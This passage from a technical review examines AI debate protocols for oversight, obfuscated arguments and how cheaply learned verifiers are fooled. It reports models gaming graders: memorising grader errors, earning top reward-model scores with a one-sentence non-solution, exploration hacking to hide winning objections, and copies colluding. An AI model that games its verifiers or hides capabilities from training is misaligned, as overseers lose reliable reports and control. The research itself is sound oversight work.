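answers to the disputed question. For K = 1, this is 192 · 150² · ln 100, or about 20 million. At a minute per answer, one disputed step would take 166 working years of 2,000 hours. For K = 10, the number is about 2 billion.

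The judge needs so many answers because Alice loses if the sampled share differs from her stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600 for K = 1. In the caffeine review, if Alice states a probability of 75 per cent, the share among the sampled raters must lie between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent. A few dozen answers would be enough to catch her if just a fifth of raters saw the flaw, but the judge must also catch tiny errors that she could repeat at every step. The proof uses a conservative bound on sampling error, but even the usual normal approximation gives a requirement of about 2 million answers.

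Brown-Cohen and colleagues correctly call the number constant, because it is the same for a review of a thousand steps as for one of a trillion. But people could also do the review directly, answering each question once. For K = 1, the published protocol saves human effort only when the review needs more than 20 million judgements.

These figures describe one version of the protocol, and a better analysis might lower them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory or other computing time.

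### Predictions, copies and complete arguments

During training, only the judge asks real people. The debaters have to predict what people would say from what they learned before and during the debates. In the proof for K = 1, an honest Alice states each probability to within about 0.08 percentage points. She gets this accuracy by sampling the oracle about 80 million times per step in a computation of a million steps. If she says 76 per cent when the truth is 75, Bob can stop the debate there and win, even though the claim she is defending is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may assume AI systems know more about human judgement than they do, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

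The joint draw also works only if the copies can't communicate. If Alice's copy could see Bob's number before choosing its own, it could produce any total and so choose every outcome. The copies may agree on a plan beforehand, since the theorem covers every dishonest strategy, but an honest debater's number must be truly random. A language model that nearly always picked 0.7 would make the draw predictable. The Lean version avoids this problem by taking its random numbers from outside the debate.

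The argument must also exist in full as a polynomial-length transcript that people could check step by step if they had the time. Some correct answers may have no such transcript, for instance if a model has learned a subtle pattern from millions of examples and can't break it down into steps. If a dishonest debater is allowed to leave out steps, it can produce an argument with an error that neither side can find.

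### The honest opponent

The soundness condition assumes a specific opponent, Bob (B), who follows the protocol. If Bob says nothing or points to a correct step, the judge always accepts a false transcript. If one step is false and Bob checks a random 90 per cent of the steps, he misses the false one one time in ten, and the judge accepts the transcript. If Alice and Bob are copies of a model and share a blind spot, Bob may miss the same kind of error in every debate.

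This dependence grows after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running debates in deployment without any human feedback and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so a person who reads the answer relies on Bob to object if it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models with proper incentives and equal abilities, and they are particularly worried by its assumption that one of them is truthful. The original game did require equal ability, and Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Equal ability matters less in doubly-efficient debate, because Alice has to write out every step and Bob only needs enough computing power to check those steps, however powerful she is.

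Bob also doesn't have to value the truth, as long as exposing a false step is his best way to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the debate as a game in which the side with the correct answer always has a polynomial-time strategy with the higher expected reward. Training through self-play, in which a model competes against itself, should therefore favour honesty. But the theorem proves only that such a strategy exists. Training might not find it, and two copies of one model might cooperate instead of competing.

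Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show to close this gap. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, is built around a later debate protocol that has the same problem. Efficient models that play close to the optimum must exist. Training must also have converged on strategies that are nearly as good as any available to either side, not just better than similar ones.

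Buhl and colleagues consider the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strong moves so that training can't reinforce them. Bob might, for example, never use a counterargument he wants to hide. They propose, among other checks, keeping Alice fixed and training Bob further. If Alice's reward then drops sharply, the earlier Bob had left winning objections unused. However, the check will miss those objections if Bob keeps avoiding them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. Their argument also requires the human answers to be free of large systematic errors, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

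Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Keeping a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this.

Recent experiments by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, suggest that even an imperfect opponent can help. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose many solutions to coding, puzzle and formal-proof tasks, then selected among them using the verdict of a weaker model, the judge. On the coding tasks, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic reduced this effect on the coding and proof tasks. Also selecting the critic's strongest objections brought no clear further gain, but the main comparison used only 28 questions, so noise could have hidden a small gain. The group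 selected among finished texts without training the models, so the experiments don't show whether training would produce a reliable Bob.

The critics had to write without thinking first. They often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding the real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. In the theorem, Bob names one step and the judge checks it, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether the judge trusts him. But a judge that reads the whole exchange may reject a correct objection because of the false ones before it.

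## Obfuscated arguments and soundness relative to the prover's own computation

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step of her argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. The version of a computation that people can judge may have far more steps than an AI system could write down, even if the system's own version is short.

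The alternative is recursive debate. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob picks one, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a claim a person can judge. The earlier debate about the number of primes from 1 to 16 worked this way, and Bob won because he could tell which half of the range had the false count. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated argument problem, in which both debaters know that an argument contains an error but neither can locate it with feasible computation. Bob then can't tell which subclaim is false.

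### A flaw that neither side can find

A computer can quickly show that a number is composite without finding a factor. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the factors of a large number, and RSA encryption depends on this.

Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each, and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten equal intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. The smaller prime lies in one of the intervals, so exactly one of her ten claims is false. Both debaters have run the fast primality test and know that one claim is false, but neither knows which.

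Bob picks an interval, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, after about 308 rounds. If Bob can only guess, his chance of arriving at the factor is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. If he misses it, the judge sees a number that doesn't divide N, and Alice wins. If Bob could reliably choose the right interval, he could factor N this way and so break RSA. Alice doesn't need that ability, because she only has to keep denying that there is a factor.

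If the judge rejected every long argument that Bob doubts to avoid being fooled, a dishonest Bob could defeat a correct one by saying that some step must be wrong but that he can't tell which. Checking a random step would rarely distinguish the correct argument from an obfuscated one, because almost all of the obfuscated argument's steps are also correct. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell the two apart without checking a large part of the argument.

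They don't think the primality argument would mislead a careful judge, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about primality tests, so a failure to find a factor means little. They worry more about arguments without such an obvious warning sign, and they describe how to construct them.

To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither side can settle, such as "the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even". She then makes two claims:

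1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If the digit is odd, the first is false, and if it is even, the second is false because F is false. Alice can split each claim again with another unsettled statement. After 20 levels she has about a million claims, only one of them is false, and neither side knows which. In a real debate, she would choose statements that sound relevant to the question.

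### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem when people debated physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They wanted judges who reasoned carefully but didn't know too much physics, so each judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The researchers had already changed the rules several times to stop other tricks. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers required a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement to explain what it meant. No rule they tried removed obfuscated arguments, and as far as the researchers could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

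Honest arguments could also become long and fragile. Two worked examples of honest arguments had around 30 claims each, with less than half of each argument written down. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about one of the final claims to side with the honest debater.

This is good evidence that people can construct such arguments, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed. The researchers were looking for examples, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In debates without a fixed structure, the tactic was less clearly useful because a dishonest debater had many other tactics. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes still considered it plausible that such arguments are hard to construct for most claims. Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

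The problem also limits what debate can achieve in theory. With unlimited debaters and cross-examination, a judge can settle claims in NEXP, whose written proofs may be exponentially long. If the honest debater has only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only claims in MA, the class of claims with a written proof that a randomised verifier can check in polynomial time. In the worst case, then, recursion fails to make longer arguments checkable, which was its purpose.

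### Estimating instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false subclaim to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then show where his estimates are wrong, which she cannot do if neither of them can find the flaw.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint. The corrected version uses a number ρ that limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be, and d levels of subclaims. At the start, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and Alice earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches her answer. The rounds then run from k = d down to k = 1.

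1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
3. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether it makes the current claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she receives 1/ρᵏ times this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of that amount.
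4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for it.

At the end, a person judges the last claim, and Alice receives a reward by the same rule but without the factor 1/ρᵏ. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

### How errors grow

Bob might try to cheat by moving gradually from a badly wrong estimate to correct ones. If tiny errors about the subclaims could justify a large error about the main claim, Alice would never catch him in a large inconsistency. The protocol therefore requires stability. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the claim.

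Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three subclaims are, and in fact all three are true. If Bob gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false and treats them as independent, the claim comes out false with probability 2.8 per cent. But he can correlate his errors by giving each of the three pairs a 5 per cent chance of being false together. Each subclaim is still false only 10 per cent of the time, but the claim is now false 15 per cent of the time. No other correlation makes the claim false more often, so ρ = 1.5. The first preprint required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the claim, while the corrected version allows them to grow by a factor of ρ.

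Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest possible ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in complexity theory. This quantity depends on the rule that combines the subclaims and on their answers.

| The claim is true if | Answers to the subclaims | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of 10 holds | 1 holds | 1 |
| most of 3 hold | all 3 hold | 1.5 |
| most of 3 hold | 2 hold | 2 |
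| most of 1,000 hold | 700 hold | 3.5 |
| all 10 hold | all 10 hold | 10 |
| most of 1,000 hold | 505 hold | 101 |

For the majority rules, the sensitivity is the number of subclaims that hold, divided by the number that would have to fail to reverse the verdict. If 700 of 1,000 studies support the claim, for example, 200 would have to fail, so the sensitivity is 700/200 = 3.5.

Stability protects an honest Alice. Suppose the answer is yes, every split is a three-way majority in which the subclaims all agree, and there are five levels. Bob's first estimate is 70 per cent, an error of 0.3. To stay consistent, he needs an error of at least 0.2 on some subclaim, then 0.13 on the next level, and so on. Alice always follows the largest error. Each time the error shrinks by a factor of 1.5, the payment for exposing it grows by the same factor, so Bob gains nothing by delaying exposure. He gains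 about 0.026 from the false estimate at the start and loses about 0.040 later. An honest Alice therefore earns at least 1/1.5⁶, or about 0.088, on average over the protocol's random draws.

### Probabilities that Alice can't improve on

When Alice lies, Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In the earlier example with ten intervals, if the factor is equally likely to be in each, Bob states that exactly one interval contains a factor and gives each a 10 per cent chance. He is therefore 90 per cent confident that interval 4 contains no factor.

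Suppose Alice picks interval 4 and says that 90 per cent is too low, and suppose a judge could settle the matter at once. She gains 0.1 if the interval has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also has an expected gain of 0. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

For a particular N, however, the factor is always in the same interval. If it is in interval 7, Alice gains 0.1 each time she picks interval 4 for this N. Bob's estimates are good only on average over many numbers, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an individual question.

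In general, Alice may have partial knowledge that Bob has to take into account. The proof constructs Bob by correcting his mistakes one at a time. It starts with a Bob who gives all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. If some test based on Alice's program can distinguish his answers from the true ones with an average difference of at least δ, the proof shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. It repeats this until no such test works, which takes at most about 2^q/δ² corrections. Alice then can't exploit his remaining errors.

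The finished Bob contains all these corrections and runs Alice's program many times. His size depends on how many corrections he needs, not on how hard the subclaims are. But nobody can carry out this construction for hard questions, because measuring how well a test works requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists, so training would have to find him in some other way.

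### For every prover, a larger estimator

For questions of length n, the theorem can be written as follows.

For every prover A in a given class, there is an estimator B of size about q · 2³^q · n · d²/η² such that

average reward of A ≤ Pr[A answers correctly] / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here B may run A's program at each of its gates, and both the average and the probability are over the questions. The slack η is the extra reward that Alice might still obtain by lying. An honest Alice who knows the answers earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on questions with stable arguments, so frequent lying lowers her reward if η is small enough. The bound on a dishonest Alice holds even if her arguments are unstable.

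In this theorem, Bob is chosen after Alice and must be larger than she is, whereas in doubly-efficient debate one honest Bob works against every Alice, however much she computes. So if developers train a Bob and then replace Alice with a much stronger model, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the old Bob is still good enough.

This also differs from soundness in an argument system, which holds for a fixed verifier against every prover below a fixed size. Prover-estimator debate sets no fixed limit on the prover's size and needs no cryptographic assumption, but the honest side's computation has to grow with the dishonest side's. In the comments on the post, Irving says Bob has to know what Alice knows. He suggests making them similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or her context. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to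 Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

The bound on Bob's size is very large in small cases. With five levels of three-way majorities, ρ = 1.5 and η = 0.01, it is

3 · 2⁹ · 5² / 0.01² ≈ 4 × 10⁸

times the length of the question, leaving out an unspecified constant. The complete argument has only 3⁵ = 243 final claims, so checking them all would be far easier.

A slack of 0.01 is also quite loose. An honest Alice earns about 0.088, so one who answers 11 per cent of the questions wrongly could earn as much. Lowering that error rate to 1 per cent requires η ≈ 0.0009 and raises the bound to about 5 × 10¹⁰ times the length of the question.

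The theorem becomes informative only for very large problems. Each further level triples the number of final claims and shrinks the honest reward by a factor of 1.5. The slack has to shrink with the reward, so the bound grows by slightly more than a factor of 2.25. For a question of 1,000 bits and a slack of a tenth of the honest reward, the bound falls below the number of final claims only at 101 levels, where there are more than 10⁴⁸ claims. No computer could handle either number. A much smaller Bob may exist, since the general proof gives only an upper bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

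### Rejecting sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol. Bob gives no probabilities, and Alice has to keep every split below an agreed sensitivity ρ. The debate starts with Alice's answer to the main question. Each of the d levels then proceeds as follows.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must give the verdict she is defending, or she loses.
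2. Bob computes the sensitivity of the rule at the answers Alice gave. If it is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the subclaims at random, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.

At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's, and loses if it doesn't.

Bob assigns the subclaims non-negative weights t₁, …, t_q so that every set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. Among all such weights, he takes those with the smallest sum, which is again the fractional block sensitivity, by linear programming duality. He then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

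If Alice's verdict is false, reversing all her false answers would change it. The false answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, out of a sum of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at the next level, where Alice again has to defend a false answer. Over d levels, Bob arrives at a false final claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

Suppose Alice says that all three subclaims of a three-way majority are true, although the claim is false. Bob gives each a weight of 1/2, for a sum of 1.5, and so picks each with probability 1/3. At least two of them must be false, so he picks a false one with probability at least 2/3. Over five levels, his chance of catching the lie is at least

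1/1.5⁵ = (2/3)⁵ ≈ 13 per cent.

Alice never loses when her answer is correct, so one loss in repeated runs is enough to reject it. If she is lying, she wins all k runs with probability at most 0.87ᵏ, and 33 runs bring this below 1 per cent. The person then judges at most 33 final claims instead of 243.

Alice saves no work at this size. In each run she answers 15 subclaims, so 33 runs take 495 answers, more than the 363 subclaims in the whole argument. With 20 levels, about 15,300 runs give the same confidence, while the complete argument has 3.5 billion final claims.

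These figures assume that the three subclaims always agree. If Alice says that two are true and one is false, the sensitivity is 2, and she loses under a limit of 1.5. Raising the limit to 2 would allow such splits, but the guaranteed chance of catching a lie over five levels would fall to about 3 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent confidence would then take 146 runs.

### Soundness against an unlimited Alice

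The calculation makes no assumption about how Alice chooses her answers. Even if she has unlimited computing power and has studied Bob's program in advance, she can't predict his random picks, so in each run she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The protocol therefore has statistical soundness, although it is intended for debaters with limited computation.

Bob needs only the combining rule, Alice's answers and some random numbers. He doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true. For a majority rule, he can write down the weights immediately, but an arbitrary rule with q subclaims can require him to consider up to 2^q sets of answers. People can write and inspect his whole strategy as a program, so the judge could run it without a second AI system. This removes the risk that a trained Bob shares Alice's blind spots, but a mistake by the person who judges the last claim would still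 go unnoticed.

An honest Alice must also be able to find splits with low sensitivity and answer every subclaim in them. The combining rule must be valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct verdict. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check this.

The guarantee holds for each question, so any false answer to any question has the same minimum chance of losing. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Alice might do well on a few unusual questions if Bob does better on the others.

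Li and colleagues also describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Alice can guarantee a win by answering correctly and using suitable splits, even if Bob is dishonest. Bob can expose a wrong answer with high probability by following the protocol, whichever lies Alice tells. The claim about Bob applies to the repeated debate. In a single run, if he happened to know which subclaim was false, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random.

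Prover-estimator debate gives only the weaker guarantee that, for each strategy Alice might commit to, Bob has a reply that works well. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when the best strategy doesn't depend on the opponent.

### Why a better protocol can't ask much less

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions the person must be asked. Suppose every split in an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final claims are different questions. Any checker that decides correctly with probability at least 99 per cent must then ask the person at least 0.98 · ρᵈ questions. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob.

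For five levels with ρ = 1.5, the minimum is 8 questions, and the protocol uses 33. At 20 levels, the minimum is about 3,260, and the protocol uses 15,300. No protocol can therefore improve on this one by more than a modest factor on the same argument.

The proof uses groups of final claims for which changing every answer would reverse the main verdict. In the five-level example, some of these groups contain only 32 of the 243 claims. If a checker asks four questions, there is a group that it has at most a 4/7.6, or 53 per cent, chance of asking about. If the person's answers to all the claims in this group were different, the correct verdict would change, but the checker would miss the difference in at least 47 per cent of cases.

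The bound treats human judgement as an oracle. It also applies to one particular argument, so Alice might find a lower-sensitivity argument for the same claim. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could do better by exploiting limits on Alice's computation.

### Which true claims are lost

Alice's argument that N is prime fails in the first round. It depends on all ten intervals being free of factors, so its sensitivity is 10, above a limit of 1.5. Bob can reject it without knowing anything about N. Raising the limit to 10 would allow the argument, but Bob's guaranteed chance of finding the error over 308 levels would then be 10⁻³⁰⁸.

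If N is prime, the same argument is correct. Alice knows that no interval contains a factor, because she has learned from the fast test that N is prime. The protocol still rejects her, so she needs another argument. This hardly matters for primality, because a computer can run the test directly. The opposite claim, that N has a factor, passes easily if Alice knows a factor. She names the interval that contains it, and the sensitivity is 1 because the verdict depends only on that interval.

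The protocol fails to accept true claims whose only known arguments need many steps that all have to be right. A mathematical proof with 50 necessary steps has sensitivity 50 if Alice presents them all at once. If she presents them in pairs, each split has sensitivity 2, still above 1.5. A claim that a program has no security holes has the same form, because one hole in any part makes it false.

For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters prove the precise subclaims in Lean and using debate only for those that rest on noisy evidence. This wouldn't help with the contract whose 1,000 clauses must all be acceptable, because the debaters can't prove in Lean that a clause is acceptable.

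Some sensitive arguments can become stable if Alice has several independent pieces of evidence for each step and the step counts as true when most of them support it. But neither protocol checks that the evidence is independent, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that safety with this method depends on establishing independence by other means.

Barnes commented on the post that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano used to introduce the problem. It still excludes arguments whose steps must all be correct. A model may also have learned things for which it has no compact and stable argument. She cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without seeing translated texts.

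She hopes for a protocol that can identify arguments in which the debaters would easily find any flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, so a long proof made of such lemmas may deserve trust even though every step is necessary. Neither protocol distinguishes such proofs from arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Under a limit of 1.5, Bob rejects both the argument about the ten intervals and a 50-step proof that any mathematician could check.

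## Is a bounded adversary a meaningful threat model for natural-language reasoning?

The debate protocols all end with a judgement that their theorems assume to be right. If a learned verifier makes that judgement, its users need to know which provers it can withstand. Cryptographers usually answer such questions with a threat model in which the attacker has limited computation. For this model to make sense for natural-language reasoning, four things have to be true:

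1. Every real prover has limited computation.
2. Below some known budget, fooling the verifier is infeasible.
3. Something other than the verifier settles whether a claim is false.
4. Attackers' budgets stay below the known limit.

A limit on the prover's computation is a weak basis for a soundness guarantee about a learned verifier of natural-language reasoning. Real provers have limited computation, but small budgets were enough to fool most of the learned verifiers that researchers have attacked. In addition, for many claims in ordinary language, only someone's judgement can settle whether they are false. Limits on other resources, such as the number of attempts, work better because developers can test them.

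### What counts as the prover's computation

Nobody can run a computation of 2²⁵⁶ steps, so it is safe to assume that real adversaries are bounded. It is harder to decide which computation the bound should cover. A language model may write an argument in seconds, but its training was a much longer search, and the model can reuse whatever that search found with almost no further computation. Suppose a search costs £1 million and finds a sentence that gets a false claim accepted. If the sentence works for any false claim, using it a million times brings the average down to £1 per claim, but if it works for only one, each further claim costs another £1 million. A limit on the time per argument therefore protects the verifier only if what a search finds for one claim doesn't work for others.

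In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", and rewarded them according to a grader's verdicts. Some graders accepted wrong answers. When a model answered training questions wrongly, its own grader accepted the answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

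Another experiment used a grader whose mistakes followed no learnable pattern: it accepted a fixed, random-looking 35 per cent of all wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 per cent on new questions, about the rate expected by chance. The models had memorised individual mistakes of the grader, like a cheating prover with a stored list of false claims.

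Habits of form did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Models also learned to avoid a whole kind of question. In one set of runs, Yue and Vance changed the verdict from "accept" to "reject" on twelve correct training answers, all capitals of former states. The share of other such capitals that the model knew but refused to name rose from 5 to 90 per cent. This is a failure of completeness, because the grader rejected true answers. But if a model can learn to avoid a category from a dozen verdicts, it may learn just as quickly to exploit a verifier that wrongly accepts a recognisable category of claims.

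In mathematical word problems, plausible mistakes carried over to new questions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write answers, judge them without an answer key and train on its own verdicts. On 1,319 questions not used in training, the judge accepted 65 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 91 per cent afterwards. One possible reason Yue and Vance found so little carry-over is that a wrong capital is just a name, whereas wrong calculations can share a pattern that looks right.

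A meaningful limit on computation has to include the search that came before the argument and specify how many claims that search may be used for.

### How cheaply provers can fool current judges

No known reduction shows that a trained network is hard to fool, as one does for the verifier in Kilian's protocol. Attempts to fool learned verifiers have mostly succeeded, so the threat model is hard to defend by analogy with SHA-256, which people trust because attacks on it have failed.

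The table shows results from Zhou and from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which studied process reward models. The first two rows show the share of wrong answers accepted, the third shows the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate, and the rest show the average score of eight flawed solutions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Verifier | What the attacker used | Before | After |
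|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B, judging school mathematics | At most 1,024 verdicts during training | 65% | 91% |
| Zhou | Three judges that must all accept | Training on their joint verdict | 41% | 73% |
| Zhou | Qwen3-1.7B, judging programs | Best of 16 attempts | 20 points | 59 points |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Skywork-1.5B step grader | Weights, 1,000 search steps, 100 added word pieces | 0.31 | 0.92 |
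| Tiwari and colleagues | Skywork-7B step grader | The same | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen-7B step grader | The same | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The 1,024 verdicts come from two rounds of training, each with 128 questions and four answers per question. In the earlier example of Kilian's protocol, searching for collisions was an attacker's best strategy only if it could make more than 2¹⁰⁸ hash evaluations.

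After Zhou's training, the judge passed 94 per cent of all answers, although only 20 per cent were right. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning at length. In a test where the model could reason first, it was right about 84 per cent of the time before training, and after training the judge's pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points. But soundness concerns only false claims, and the judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers in that test.

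An attacker doesn't need to train a model. For the third row, a model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge's verdicts were used to choose one. Compared with taking the first program, this made the judge far more confident but raised the share of programs that passed hidden tests only from 27 to 29 per cent.

The failed attack in the last row is weak evidence that the grader is robust, because a second experiment defeated the same grader. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with this grader's scores as the reward, and within 100 steps the model received the maximum score while solving none of the problems. It learned to write one sentence announcing a solution and then stop. The grader looks for the first wrong step, and this text had no step that could be wrong. Balcan and colleagues had pointed out the same gap, noting that a trace of true but irrelevant statements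 would pass a step checker.

With the smaller Skywork grader, the model's score rose above 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. Rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43 per cent of the gain in score.

Tiwari and colleagues report that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimising against a learned grader eventually worsens true performance, and that a larger grader delays this without preventing it. The newer work extends the finding to step-by-step graders and to language models that judge without an answer key.

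Most of these verifiers are small, and stronger models are probably harder to fool. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that among older judges, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 81 per cent of responses with no real content, GPT-4o 15 per cent and o1 6 per cent. But newer judges can fail even when nobody optimises against them. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested judges on university-level proofs, including supposed proofs of a false statement. Some models invented algebraic facts to prove it, and nearly every frontier judge gave those proofs 0.9 out of 1.0. On another flawed problem, judges took marks off solutions that correctly gave a counterexample.

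Developers can retrain a verifier on the texts that have fooled it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents judges that resist the known content-free responses after such training. However, Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, sort attacks into types and prove that repairing a verifier against fewer than all the types guarantees nothing about the worst type left. In a simulation with 576 types, repairs against 96 per cent of them left one that was still 62 per cent as severe as the worst original attack.

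They also repaired a real grader and attacked it again. The share of successful attacks fell from 14.8 per cent to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent, and the largest increase in score fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. This is a real improvement against the types of attack they searched for. To cover every attack, they need more structure:

worst error ≤ ε + L · r.

Here ε is the largest error on the attacks tested, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L limits how fast the grader's error can change with distance. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that their 25 types don't cover natural-language reasoning in this sense, and it is hard to see what other set would, since adding the word "not" can turn a true step into a false one.

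One defence in Zhou's study does have a bound that holds for every prover. The judge solves the problem without seeing the prover's answer and accepts only if the two answers match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ share of those problems that the judge itself gets wrong.

The judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, which limits how often it can accept a wrong answer to about 7 per cent, and it accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong answers. The prover's computing power doesn't affect this limit because the prover can't influence the judge's solution. But the limit is an average, so a prover that chooses the problems could choose the ones the judge gets wrong. The method also needs answers short enough to compare and a judge that can solve the problem alone. The second requirement gives up the main attraction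 of interactive proofs, which let a verifier check what it couldn't have worked out.

### What makes a claim false

A text can fool a verifier only if the claim it supports is false. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict their model to statements with a decidable truth value. Identifying which mathematical claims qualify is easy, but deciding whether an interpretation of a contract or a forecast about a policy qualifies is much harder.

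Whether a theorem is true does not depend on a verifier's decision. A machine-checked proof covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the prose, as the example of subtraction in Lean showed. Many published results lack even that check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification.

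A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean's kernel will reject a faithful formal version of an argument that depends on a wrong sign, but it can accept a proof when the mistake is in the statement or its hypotheses.

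Suppose a paper says that every prime number is the sum of two squares, while its Lean version covers only primes that don't leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The formal theorem is true and Lean's kernel accepts its proof, but the paper's claim is false, because 7 is not the sum of two squares. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the two statements, which is again a judgement about natural language.

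This happens in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five collections of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true. They also describe a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were right.

A paper also makes claims about prior work, which no formal proof covers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, came with a Lean proof for each argument. OpenAI also said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

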